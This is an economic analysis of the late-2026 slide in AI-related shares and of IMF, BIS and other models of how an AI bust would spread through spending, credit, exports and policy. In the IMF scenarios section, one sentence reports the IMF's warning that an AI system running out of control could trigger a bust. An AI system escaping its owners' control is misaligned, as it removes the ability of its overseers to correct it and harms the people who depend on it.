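| December 4 | 2.4% | 1.5% | about 12% |

Shares in data center companies had begun to fall in mid-October. Barclays downgraded the server makers Dell and HPE and the storage company NetApp, arguing that businesses spend only 5 percent of their technology budgets on AI and that high memory prices had inflated the three companies' sales. *Data centre and cloud shares slide amid AI gloom* (Kobie, 2026) reports that Dell fell 11 percent in a day, Oracle 9 percent and CoreWeave 15 percent. Dell's shares had more than quadrupled in the previous year, so the loss was small compared with the gain.

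Alphabet suffered almost all the damage on October 29. Its shares fell 12.6 percent, their worst day since the company listed more than 20 years ago, and it lost about $500 billion in value. Its revenue had grown 25 percent, but analysts had expected more, and its capital spending had exceeded the cash its business brought in. Fortune's *Alphabet’s stock has worst day in over 20 years* (2026) reports that four out of five companies in the S&P 500 rose that day. Microsoft, which still had cash left over after its capital spending, fell only slightly. Investors seemed to be judging how each company spent its money rather than giving up on AI.

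The fall of November 5 was much broader. Two days earlier, Democrats had won both houses of Congress and many governorships, and voters had passed most of 41 local measures to slow data center construction. AMD, which makes AI chips, fell 17 percent, Nvidia 9 percent and the neocloud Nebius 15 percent, according to The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026). Amazon and Alphabet fell only 2.2 percent each. By November 13 the Nasdaq had regained about half of its November 5 loss.

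The following week was the Nasdaq's worst since March 2020, and its companies lost more than $4 trillion in value. The main index of chip shares fell 17.1 percent in its worst week since 2001. Nvidia's shares fell 23 percent even though the company had just reported that its quarterly revenue had more than doubled. Japan's and South Korea's main share indexes each lost more than 5 percent on the last day of the week.

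Prices then rebounded, but fell again on December 4 after the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's revenue was nearly 20 percent below its internal target for the quarter. The Nasdaq closed that day at 24,187, almost 7 percent above its November 20 low. It had recovered about a third of its losses since October 6.

### What caused the November fall

High interest rates were probably not the immediate cause. The yield on ten-year American government bonds passed 5.3 percent in October, its highest since 2002, the same month the Nasdaq set its record. Between October 29 and November 20 the yield barely changed, from 4.94 to 4.93 percent, while the Nasdaq fell 14 percent. High rates do hurt fast-growing companies most, because they reduce the value today of profits that are years away. In the dividend example, raising the required return from 10 to 10.5 percent lowers the fair price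 by 11 percent if expected growth is 6 percent, but by only 6 percent if growth is 2 percent.

Rates did matter indirectly, because companies that depend on borrowed money have had trouble raising it since rates climbed in late summer. This fits the timing, since neocloud shares began to fall weeks before the election. Investors also expected the Federal Reserve to keep raising rates.

The best evidence that the election mattered comes from November 4, the day after the vote. The market as a whole rose strongly, but Gioino (2026) reports in *Wall Street’s best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day* that the power producer Vistra fell 14 percent and Vertiv, which makes power and cooling equipment, fell 13 percent, while some of the largest technology companies rose. One would expect this if investors thought that companies would build fewer data centers but that demand for AI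 would hold up. Suppliers would get fewer orders, while the owners of existing data centers would spend less and face less competition.

On November 5, however, the hyperscalers fell too, so investors must have had other worries. Some technology companies had reported weak earnings, and Asian markets had fallen overnight. EconoTimes' *U.S. Stocks Erase Midterm Gains* (2026) cautions that market reports did not establish the election as the only cause. Still, the bank UBS estimated that construction pauses could threaten about 30 percent of the data center capacity that companies expect to add in the United States in 2028.

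Nvidia's leadership crisis was a third possible cause. Its chief executive and co-founder, Jensen Huang, resigned in November amid a personal scandal and questions about how some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had reached China. Regulators were also reportedly investigating the company's accounts. If the crisis had been the main cause, the shares of Nvidia's competitors should have risen, or at least fallen much less. The table shows how far four chipmakers fell on November 20 and on December 4, the day after senators questioned Huang. The November figures come from *Bruising sell-off in artificial intelligence stocks continued* (Troise and Veiga, 2026), and most of the December figures come from *Wall Street ends in the red as tech stocks stumble* (The Brussels Times, 2026).

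| Company | November 20 | December 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 13.8% | 7.8% |
| AMD | 13.3% | 8.0% |
| Broadcom | 12.1% | 7.8% |
| Micron | 13.9% | 4.5% |

AMD and Broadcom compete with Nvidia, but their shares fell almost as much on both days. The scandal probably explains some of the gap between Nvidia's 23 percent loss over the week and the chip index's 17 percent. It may also have made investors nervous about the whole industry. Nvidia's shares jumped when the board reinstated Huang on November 23, and the wider market rebounded at the same time.

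Anthropic's listing coincided with the worst of the fall. The company sold its shares at $83 each. On November 19, their first day of trading, they rose as high as $115.10 and closed at $97.17, and the next day they fell 9.1 percent. Investors may have sold other AI shares to buy Anthropic's. But Anthropic raised only $81.3 billion, about 2 percent of the market value Nasdaq companies lost that week, so such sales can't explain much of the fall unless prices were already fragile.

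Anthropic's listing may have mattered more for the information it provided. Before it, investors who wanted to bet on the leading labs had to buy shares in chipmakers or hyperscalers. The listing let them buy shares in a lab directly and showed them the price at which others were willing to sell. Croucher suggests that the debut tested AI valuations at a time when borrowing was no longer cheap. Even so, investors who bought at the offer price were still up 6 percent on November 20, which suggests that investors had not completely lost faith in AI.

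Shares in chipmakers, neoclouds and power companies fell heavily, while those of the hyperscalers fell less. The best explanation is that investors had doubts about how much more building lenders would finance and voters would allow. The scandal and the listing probably deepened the week's losses. By December 4, disappointing revenue at OpenAI had added a more basic worry about demand.

### Why neoclouds fell furthest

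Between October 6 and November 5, CoreWeave and Nebius lost at least half their value, while the Nasdaq lost 12 percent. CoreWeave fell another 12 percent on December 4.

Debt magnifies shareholders' losses. Suppose a neocloud has assets worth $10 billion and owes $7 billion. If the assets lose 15 percent of their value, the shareholders' stake halves, from $3 billion to $1.5 billion. Shareholders in a hyperscaler with the same assets but only $0.5 billion of debt would lose 16 percent. Investors in neoclouds may therefore have been only slightly more pessimistic about AI than investors in Microsoft.

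Unlike hyperscalers, neoclouds also need to keep raising money, and a falling share price makes this harder. If its share price halves, a company has to sell twice as many new shares to raise the same amount, which leaves existing shareholders with a smaller part of the business. Lenders see the lower price as a warning and ask for more interest.

On November 5, insuring CoreWeave's debt against default for five years cost a record 12.68 percent of the amount insured per year. If lenders would recover 40 percent of their money after a default, an insurer charging that price breaks even when the chance of default is about 21 percent a year. Insurers also charge for taking the risk, so the chance they expect is lower, but the price still indicates serious doubt among lenders about whether CoreWeave will survive.

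The hyperscalers are neoclouds' main customers, so they can pass part of any slowdown on to them. A company that has rented too much computing power will usually stop renting before it leaves its own buildings empty. The Straits Times, citing Bloomberg, reports that Microsoft has tightened its oversight of some projects that Nebius, IREN and Nscale are building. Gioino says slower permits in Texas would hurt operators like CoreWeave before they affected the hyperscalers. Investors value neoclouds mainly for sites that haven't opened yet, each of which still needs power, permits, a lender and a tenant.

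### Spending, credit and jobs since October

At the end of October, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta were keeping to their large spending plans, and Microsoft expected its spending to speed up. In the week of Alphabet's fall, SpaceX borrowed $40 billion, Microsoft sold $25 billion of bonds and Meta announced that it would raise $95 billion by selling shares, as Ma (2026) reports in *An AI slowdown that takes some air out of the exuberance*. Companies set their annual budgets around the turn of the year, so their plans for 2027 will be a better test of whether lower share prices affect spending.

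Suppliers and lenders reacted sooner. Nvidia, which has invested in its customers and backed some of their loans, now says it will be "disciplined and selective" about such support. That mainly threatens the neoclouds, whose borrowing had already become much more expensive. Forecasters have since sharply cut the spending they expect from neoclouds. Hyperscalers could still borrow, though at somewhat higher spreads.

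The job market weakened in November. American employers cut 6,000 more jobs than they added, when economists had expected a gain of about 85,000. Unemployment fell to 4 percent, but mostly because people had stopped looking for work. There is little reason to blame the fall in AI shares. One month is a short time for companies to react. A slump in data center building would also have shown up first in construction, and James Knightley, ING Bank's chief international economist, told reporters that construction and manufacturing were the only encouraging parts of the report. Surveys found that consumers became more optimistic in November and December, although a longer fall in share prices could still reduce their spending.

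The weak jobs report may even have helped AI companies a little, because investors afterwards expected the Federal Reserve to raise rates twice in 2027 instead of three times.

### A slow deflation or a useful pause

Pessimists think the boom has begun to deflate. Michael Antonelli, a strategist at the investment firm Baird, told Troise and Veiga that investors were abandoning the idea that AI companies can spend without limit and still hold up the stock market. Since October, Alphabet's revenue has fallen short of forecasts, OpenAI's sales have stopped growing and voters have restricted construction. These problems lend his view important support because they have persisted, whereas the fear after DeepSeek's release that chip demand would collapse proved unfounded within months. Shares in Oracle, which depends heavily on OpenAI, fell on December 4 to their lowest price in more than three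 years, so investors who have held them since before most of the boom have lost money.

Optimists think a slowdown could make the boom last longer. Ed Yardeni, a veteran market analyst, argues that when money is harder to get, companies choose their projects more carefully and are less likely to overbuild. Richard Saperstein of the investment firm Treasury Partners says slower spending would leave hyperscalers with more cash. The research firm Oxford Economics expects that it would ease demand for chips, which would reduce inflation and take some pressure off interest rates. Ma notes that investors have wrongly announced the end of the AI boom several times.

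The weak point in Yardeni's argument is that scarce money stops the projects whose owners have little cash, which aren't necessarily the worst projects. If a neocloud with a signed customer can't get a loan while a rich company overbuilds out of fear of its rivals, the industry ends up with less capacity but not better investments.

The two sides also have different companies in mind. Hyperscalers' shares have mostly fallen by amounts that good results could reverse, and the ECB found that their earnings had broadly kept up with expectations. Shares in CoreWeave and Nebius would have to at least double from their November 5 prices to regain their early October levels. A pause of a year or two might benefit Microsoft but bankrupt some of the companies that rent computing power to it. Croucher is therefore right that the correction can do some good only as long as it doesn't turn into a credit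 crisis.

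## Models of an AI bust and its effect on the economy

A collapse in AI spending would hurt the economy in four ways: companies would invest less, shareholders would spend less, lenders would grow more cautious, and the countries that supply the equipment would lose exports. For the United States, the drop in investment would probably do the least damage.

If the hyperscalers cut this year's $777 billion of capital spending in half, U.S. output would fall directly by about $113 billion, or 0.35 percent, even if every canceled site were in the United States. This is because each $100 spent on an American data center adds about $29 to GDP. Laid-off workers would then spend less, which would add to the loss. BIS warns that the engineering and construction firms that build the sites have comparatively weak finances. Canceling one campus would have little effect on Microsoft but could bankrupt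 one of these firms.

### Three cents on the dollar

Households spend less when their shares lose value, which economists call the wealth effect. If *W* is household wealth, *C* is yearly spending and *m* is the change in spending for each dollar of wealth gained or lost, then

$$\Delta C = m \times \Delta W$$

If *m* is 3 cents, a $10 trillion loss lowers spending by $300 billion a year, or 0.9 percent of American GDP. Published estimates of *m* mostly fall between about 2 and 5 cents. Chodorow-Reich, Nenov and Simsek compared American counties with more and less stock wealth and found 3.2 cents. The table shows how the result changes with *m*.

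| Household losses | At 2 cents | At 3 cents | At 5 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 trillion | $100 billion (0.3% of GDP) | $150 billion (0.5%) | $250 billion (0.8%) |
| $10 trillion | $200 billion (0.6%) | $300 billion (0.9%) | $500 billion (1.5%) |
| $20 trillion | $400 billion (1.2%) | $600 billion (1.8%) | $1 trillion (3.1%) |

GDP would fall somewhat less than spending at first, because some of the goods people stopped buying would have come from abroad. The cut in spending takes a year or two to build up, so a drop in stock prices that reverses within weeks, like several since 2025, does little harm.

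Household spending changes by only a few cents for each dollar change in stock wealth because the richest tenth of American households own roughly nine-tenths of household-owned shares, and rich people can lose a lot of money without changing how they live. Di Maggio, Kermani and Majlesi found in Swedish records that the wealthiest 30 percent of households spent about 3 cents of each extra dollar of capital gains, while the least wealthy half spent 23 cents.

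Suppose the richest tenth cut spending by 3 cents for each dollar they lose on shares, and everyone else cuts by 10 cents. If the richest tenth bear $9 trillion of a $10 trillion loss, spending falls by $370 billion. If everyone owned the same amount of shares, the richest tenth would bear only $1 trillion of the loss, and spending would fall by $930 billion. Concentrated ownership therefore makes the fall in spending smaller. But people who own no shares, such as a waiter or a builder, can still lose work when rich customers cut back.

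By Furman's figures, a bust that erased only the share-price gains that came with AI investment would lower GDP by about 0.3 percent. A crash that spread to the rest of the market could lower it by several times as much. Relative to their income, American households' shares are now worth more than twice what they were in 2010, according to the BIS.

### Lenders and exporters

AI companies' investments in one another could turn one company's bad news into a wider loss of credit. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026) describes an IMF review of 14 circular deals since 2023. The recipients got about $300 billion in equity and $650 billion in debt, and in exchange promised $1.4 trillion of future revenue. Other counts put cloud companies' and chip designers' investments in AI labs and startups at about $100 billion, far less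 than the IMF's figure for equity alone. The IMF's figure may be higher because it includes money that investors have promised but not yet paid.

If a lab in such a deal missed its sales targets, its supplier would expect less revenue, and the supplier's stake in the lab would lose value at the same time. Lenders who had relied on that revenue would charge more interest or refuse new loans. The $950 billion of funding is about two-thirds of the $1.4 trillion, so losing access to new money could hurt the suppliers' sales while the lab still had plenty of customers.

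The damage could then reach companies unrelated to AI, such as a chain of dental clinics that needs to refinance its loan. BIS reports that direct lending funds, the largest part of private credit, now have about 15 percent of their portfolios in AI and information technology. Small and medium-sized companies rely on these funds more than large companies do, and they create a large share of new jobs.

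Countries abroad that make AI hardware would lose sales. South Korea's exports in September 2026 were more than 80 percent higher than a year earlier, and Japan's were up by a fifth, 凤凰网 reports. Domestic spending is weak in both countries, so they would struggle to replace the lost orders at home.

Foreign investors would lose money too, because American shares make up about 64 percent of a leading world index. In the bust the IMF modeled, the dollar also weakens. If American shares fall 20 percent and the dollar falls 10 percent against the yen, a Japanese pension fund that hasn't insured itself against currency changes loses 28 percent on those shares in yen. In many past crises the dollar rose instead, which reduced such losses.

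### The IMF's three scenarios

In October the IMF combined these channels in a model of the world economy. Its *World Economic Outlook* (2026) presents the results as changes from a baseline forecast, in which the world economy grows 3.4 percent in 2027 and the American economy grows 2.3 percent. That baseline already assumes that the boom in AI demand will moderate, according to *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year but warns* (Kurtenbach, 2026).

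The figures in the table come from an interview with Deniz Igan, who leads the IMF research department's work on the world economy (葛, 2026, *专访IMF研究部世界经济主管*).

| | Strong returns | Supply bottlenecks | Market correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main assumption | AI raises world productivity by 0.8% over ten years, with two-thirds of the gain in the first five | Companies spend as planned, but Asian suppliers can't keep up and productivity gains arrive late | AI's productivity gains disappoint, American shares fall 20% and credit tightens sharply |
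| World GDP compared with baseline | 0.6% higher by 2029, nearly 1% in the long run | 0.2% higher by 2029 | 1.1% lower by 2028 |
| Other results | Inflation stays moderate | American inflation is 0.4 points higher by 2028 and the Fed's interest rate about 0.7 points higher | American GDP is 1.8% lower and GDP in Asia's AI-supplying economies 1.7% lower |

In the first scenario, people benefit from AI quickly enough for supply to keep up with demand. In the second, chip prices soar, so the same budgets buy fewer machines. Americans pay more for imports, and the Fed raises interest rates even though the technology works.

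In the third scenario, the bust, the United States loses 1.8 percent of GDP, or about $585 billion a year at today's GDP. 凤凰网, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that the bust would lower world growth in 2028 by up to 1.3 percentage points, which looks inconsistent with a 1.1 percent loss of world GDP. The two figures would be consistent if world GDP were still 0.2 percent above the baseline in 2027, just before the crash. If growth would otherwise have been 3.4 percent in 2028, as in 2027, the world economy would still grow by about 2 percent, although some countries would probably be in recession.

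The IMF gives no probabilities for the scenarios and says the bust is not a forecast. Its managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, expects some turbulence even if the benefits eventually arrive, because people tend to expect too much from a new technology in its first years. The IMF also warns that an AI system running out of control, or a devastating cyberattack that used one, could destroy investors' confidence, so a bust could begin because AI was too powerful for its owners to handle.

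The optimistic scenario is surprisingly cautious, since a gain of 0.8 percent over ten years is less than 0.1 percent a year. Georgieva (2026), in *The World Can’t Afford to Get AI Wrong*, writes that AI could add about half a percentage point a year to world growth over the next decade, which would leave world GDP about 5 percent higher. Part of the difference may be that the baseline already includes some gains from AI. Still, if AI looks like a bad bet for the world when the 0.6 percent gain is compared with the 1.1 percent loss, that is mostly because of the IMF's cautious assumption about productivity.

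### When AI works and its owners still lose

BIS has modeled two ways for AI companies to lose money without the technology failing. In the first, companies spend too much because each believes that only a few winners will dominate the market. A textbook version shows why. Suppose each company's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. If *n* identical companies compete for a prize worth *V*, they will together spend

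$$\frac{n-1}{n}\,V$$

Two companies competing for a $1 trillion prize spend a combined $500 billion, and five spend a combined $800 billion. If the prize turns out to be worth only $500 billion, the five companies lose $300 billion in total. Each company's decision was still reasonable, because spending less would have made it more likely to lose to a rival.

BIS's model also includes debt and companies' investments in one another. In it, the industry's total surplus, meaning revenue minus capital spending and debt payments, shrinks as competition drives up spending. The surplus can turn negative if AI is only half as productive as companies hoped and some investors withdraw. BIS tested spending of up to $4.5 trillion from 2025 through 2030. The hyperscalers have since raised their spending plans, and the consensus forecast that Vanguard reports totals about $5.8 trillion over those years,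 though not all of that is for AI.

The second model covers the whole economy and runs to 2060. It divides households into workers, who spend most of what they earn, and owners of capital, who save more. BIS varies how many tasks AI can take over and how much companies' incentive to innovate depends on consumer demand. The natural interest rate in the table is the inflation-adjusted rate that keeps the economy at full employment with stable inflation.

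| Scenario | Economic growth | Workers' share of income | Natural interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Stays at 2% a year | Little or no fall | Unchanged |
| Bounded productivity gain | Higher by a constant amount | Little or no fall | Higher |
| Demand bottleneck | Rises, then drops below 2% | Falls substantially | Rises, then drops below its starting level |
| Transformative AI | Keeps accelerating | Falls toward zero | Higher |

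Even the bounded gain would be a permanent rise in trend growth of a kind that the BIS says has not happened since the Industrial Revolution. In the transformative case, AI improves itself.

In the demand bottleneck, AI can do more work, but too few people can afford what it produces. Suppose an economy produces $100 of goods, from which workers earn $60 and owners earn $40. Workers spend 90 percent of their income and owners 40 percent, so consumers buy $70 of the goods and companies invest the other $30. AI then raises possible output to $110, but workers would earn only $40 of that and owners $70. Consumers would buy $64 of the goods. To sell the rest, companies would have to raise investment from $30 to $46, mostly in equipment for serving customers who are buying less than before.

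Companies might do that for a while, as they do in any investment boom. But once they expect their market to shrink, they have less reason to automate the next task, and productivity growth stalls. Each company still gains by replacing its own staff, because when its former employees spend less, most of the loss falls on other businesses. BIS cites research by Falk and Tsoukalas showing that companies can therefore automate more than is good for them as a group.

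The economy could escape the bottleneck if owners spent more, if governments taxed profits and gave the money to workers, or if prices fell so far that lower wages bought more. Workers could also receive part of the profits through their pension funds. BIS says the outcome depends on quantities that nobody knows yet, including how quickly competition will reduce AI companies' profit margins and how soon their equipment will become obsolete.

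The job market so far shows little sign that AI has taken enough income from workers to cause this problem. Even if AI did, the model describes a squeeze over decades rather than a crash in 2027. But share prices reflect expected profits far in the future, so investors could sell as soon as they believed future demand would fall short.

### Bigger crashes

A 20 percent fall in share prices is mild by the standards of past busts. On November 20, the Nasdaq was 18 percent below its record, although the broader market had fallen less. Other forecasters have considered a fall of about half, like the one that followed the dot-com boom.

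Oliver Wyman's *What happens if the AI bubble bursts?* calculates that such a crash would erase about $33 trillion, more than a year of American GDP. The dot-com crash cost almost $6 trillion, or 60 percent of GDP at the time. The consulting firm expects companies to cut AI investment as well and says a significant recession could result, but it doesn't estimate the lost output.

Gita Gopinath, a Harvard economist and formerly the IMF's second-in-command, made a similar estimate in *The Economist* in October 2025. She calculated that a crash on the scale of the dot-com bust would cost American households more than $20 trillion and foreign investors more than $15 trillion. It would cut American consumption growth by 3.5 percentage points and GDP growth by 2 points, before counting any fall in investment.

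The two estimates of total losses nearly match. Gopinath's is more useful for predicting the effect on the U.S. economy because she separates American households from foreigners, who spend mostly elsewhere. A 3.5 percent cut in consumption is about $700 billion, so her estimate implies a wealth effect of roughly 3.5 cents per dollar of lost wealth, well within the usual range.

Stress tests show how banks would cope with a crash this large. The Federal Reserve's 2025 test assumed that share prices fell by 50 percent and unemployment rose to 10 percent. The Fed estimated that the 22 banks tested would together lose more than $550 billion but still have more capital than the rules require. This is good evidence that the largest banks could survive an AI crash. The test is weaker evidence about the economy because the Fed assumed the recession instead of estimating what a fall in share prices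 would cause. Many of the lenders most exposed to data centers also aren't banks, so the test doesn't cover them.

The next table compares the busts. It includes Redwood's forecast, mentioned earlier, of a modest fall in AI investment.

| Estimate | Fall in American shares | Other assumptions | Effect on the American economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood | None assumed | AI investment falls 10% in 2028 | Growth 0.1 points lower |
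| IMF | 20% | Productivity disappoints, credit tightens, exports fall | GDP 1.8% below baseline by 2028 |
| Gopinath | About 50% | Household spending only | Growth 2 points lower |
| Oliver Wyman | About 50% | Companies cut investment | Significant recession, no figure given |

The stock market crash in the IMF's scenario is less than half as large as the one in Gopinath's, but it reduces American GDP by almost as much. For every 10 percent fall in share prices, GDP drops by 0.9 percent in the IMF's scenario and by 0.4 percent in Gopinath's. The wealth effect alone can't explain the IMF's result. If $33 trillion is about half of the stock market's value, a 20 percent fall would erase about $13 trillion. American households would lose roughly $7.5 trillion of that if they bore the same share of the losses as in Gopinath's estimate. At 3 cents per dollar lost, they would cut spending by $225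 billion, or 0.7 percent of GDP, which is less than half of the drop in the IMF's scenario.

The other 1.1 points must come mainly from tighter credit, lower investment and the missing productivity gains. Assumptions about credit therefore affect the forecasts at least as much as assumptions about share prices. If the crash Gopinath describes also caused a credit squeeze as severe as the one in the IMF's scenario, American GDP could fall by more than 3 percent, close to the loss in the 2007–2009 recession.

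That total is only a rough guide, because some of the 1.1 points are lost productivity that wouldn't scale with the fall in stock prices. Standard economic models also handle panics poorly. They can estimate the effect of a one-point rise in borrowing costs, but can't easily show what happens when lenders stop lending.

### How much central banks could help

In 2001 the Federal Reserve cut its interest rate from 6.5 to 1.75 percent. It has less room to cut now, because inflation is above its target and it has been raising rates. The IMF expects world inflation of 4.7 percent this year and 4.1 percent in 2027, largely because of the war in the Middle East.

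A common rule of thumb, named after the economist John Taylor, shows how a central bank might weigh a bust against inflation:

$$\Delta i = 1.5\,\Delta\pi + 0.5\,\Delta y$$

Here *i* is the interest rate, *π* is inflation and *y* is output as a percentage of what the economy can produce. If output falls 1.8 percent, as in the IMF's bust scenario, the rule implies a rate cut of 0.9 percentage points. But if an oil shock raises inflation by 0.6 points at the same time, the rule implies no cut.

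A bust would also reduce inflation by lowering spending and making chips cheaper. If inflation fell by 1 point, the rule would call for another 1.5 points of rate cuts. The Fed would therefore have considerable room to respond to a bust alone, but much less if a new energy shock came with it. In the supply-bottleneck scenario, inflation rises by 0.4 points, so the rule calls for a rate increase of 0.6 points, close to the IMF's figure of 0.7.

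Central bankers may also misjudge the boom before it ends. Fed chairman Kevin Warsh says AI should in the long run let the economy produce more without necessarily raising inflation. If he is right and the gains arrive soon, the Fed can keep interest rates lower. Aldasoro and colleagues warn that a central bank that overestimates such gains could leave rates too low and encourage an even larger boom, while one that underestimates them could restrain the economy needlessly. They suggest adjusting policy gradually as evidence comes in.

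Lower interest rates would do little for the companies in the most trouble. A one-percentage-point cut wouldn't make CoreWeave a safe borrower, given how much it costs to insure its debt. Rate cuts would mainly help home buyers and healthy companies, whose spending could make up for some of the lost spending by AI companies.

### How much governments could spend

Governments can offset a bust by cutting taxes or spending more, but many already owe a great deal. The change in a government's debt as a share of GDP is approximately

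$$\Delta d = (r-g)\,d + p$$

where *d* is the debt as a share of GDP, *r* is the interest rate on it, *g* is the growth of GDP in money terms and *p* is the deficit before interest payments. Suppose a government owes 100 percent of GDP, pays 4 percent interest and has a deficit before interest of 2 percent. If GDP grows 5 percent, the debt rises by 1 point a year. If a bust reduces growth to 2 percent and tax losses and benefits raise the deficit to 4 percent, the debt rises by 6 points a year, before the government has spent anything on a stimulus.

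Rich countries' public finances are weaker than before. Their deficits before interest, adjusted for the business cycle, have averaged 1.9 percent of GDP since 2022, compared with 1.1 percent over the previous two decades, according to the BIS. In many countries, the interest rate on government debt is now higher than the economy's growth rate, so debt rises relative to GDP unless the government runs a surplus before interest.

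None of this would prevent the United States from borrowing in a recession, but the cost would depend on how investors react. In most busts they sell shares and buy government bonds, which lowers the government's borrowing costs. American bond yields barely moved during November's fall in share prices, but this is only one episode, and investors may have been expecting more rate increases. If yields rose in a bust, stimulus would cost more and share prices would fall further, as Vamvakidis and Wu explain.

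*IMF呼吁采取行动防范三大金融稳定风险* (耿 and 刘, 2026) reports that the IMF sees little room for governments and central banks to support the economy, so it wants them to concentrate on resilience, transparency and preparation.

### The argument over bailouts

In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government might provide a "backstop" for financing AI chips, then said OpenAI was not seeking one. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, replied that there would be no federal bailout for AI. He said the country had at least five major companies developing leading models, and that if one failed, others would take its place.

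Sacks's argument works well for a single lab. Most of a failed lab's customers can switch to a rival within weeks, while a failed large bank's customers may be unable to pay their bills the next morning. The lab's data centers also remain usable. WorldCom, one of the largest telecom companies, went bankrupt in 2002 and kept carrying phone calls and internet traffic while its creditors took over. An owner who buys a data center cheaply can charge less for tokens and still make a profit.

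The argument against a rescue is weaker if several labs and neoclouds fail together, because no rival would be strong enough to take over their contracts. Supporters of a rescue could also point to national security, since the armed forces use AI and the United States is competing with China. The government has already supported one technology company for strategic reasons, taking a stake of about 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025. But the government can block the sale of data centers to foreign buyers without rescuing the shareholders.

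The main argument against bailouts is that companies take more risks if they expect to be rescued. Suppose a lender thinks a data center has a one-in-five chance of failing, and would lose half the loan if it did. On a $100 million loan, the expected loss is $10 million, and the lender will charge enough interest to cover it. If the government promises to pay 80 percent of any loss, the lender's expected loss falls to $2 million. A project that could afford only $5 million in extra interest now gets built, and taxpayers bear the other $8 million of expected losses. Even a vague expectation of help can have some of this effect, which is a good reason for officials to rule out rescues early.

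A bailout would also hurt companies that had been careful. In a glut, rents recover only when some capacity closes or demand catches up, so public money that kept weak neoclouds running would keep down the rents other providers could charge.

Lending to the financial system is easier to justify. If good companies can't borrow because frightened lenders are hoarding cash, a central bank can lend against sound collateral at a relatively high interest rate until the panic ends. Walter Bagehot, the Victorian editor of *The Economist*, recommended this approach, which protects businesses such as dental clinics without rescuing the owners of empty data centers. In a crisis, however, officials have to decide within days which collateral is sound, and few of them would know what a three-year-old AI chip was worth.

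### What regulators could do beforehand

Regulators could begin by finding out who owes what. BIS says that companies rarely disclose the terms of circular deals and data center leases in detail, and that borrowers might pledge the same asset more than once. If two lenders have each lent $80 million against the same $100 million of chips, each believes it is well protected, but together they are owed $60 million more than the chips are worth. A public register of pledged chips would expose this double pledging at little cost. Requiring companies to publish their guarantees and lease exit clauses would help lenders judge how much of a hyperscaler's promised rent they can count on.

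耿 and 刘 report that the IMF also wants regulators to limit borrowing by AI companies, private credit funds and other nonbank lenders. The IMF is equally concerned about funds that let investors withdraw money faster than the funds can sell their loans. Longer notice periods for withdrawals would reduce the danger of a run, though investors might then demand higher returns.

Banks can prepare without waiting for new rules. Oliver Wyman advises them to test their business against share price falls of 30, 40 and 50 percent and to add up their total exposure to AI, including loans to funds that lend to data centers. A bank might find that its property, technology and fund-lending departments have all financed the same data center campus. Regulators could make such tests more revealing by having every bank assume the same bust, in which hyperscalers cut their spending, chips lose most of their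 resale value and private credit funds draw on their credit lines at once.

Limits on borrowing work best while credit is plentiful, and it may no longer be plentiful for the weakest AI companies in the United States. A strict new limit on lending to neoclouds now could cause the defaults it was meant to prevent. Regulators could instead require more disclosure immediately and apply tighter rules only to new loans, leaving existing ones to mature. The hyperscalers can still borrow easily, so limiting any one lender's exposure to them would do less harm now than in a panic.
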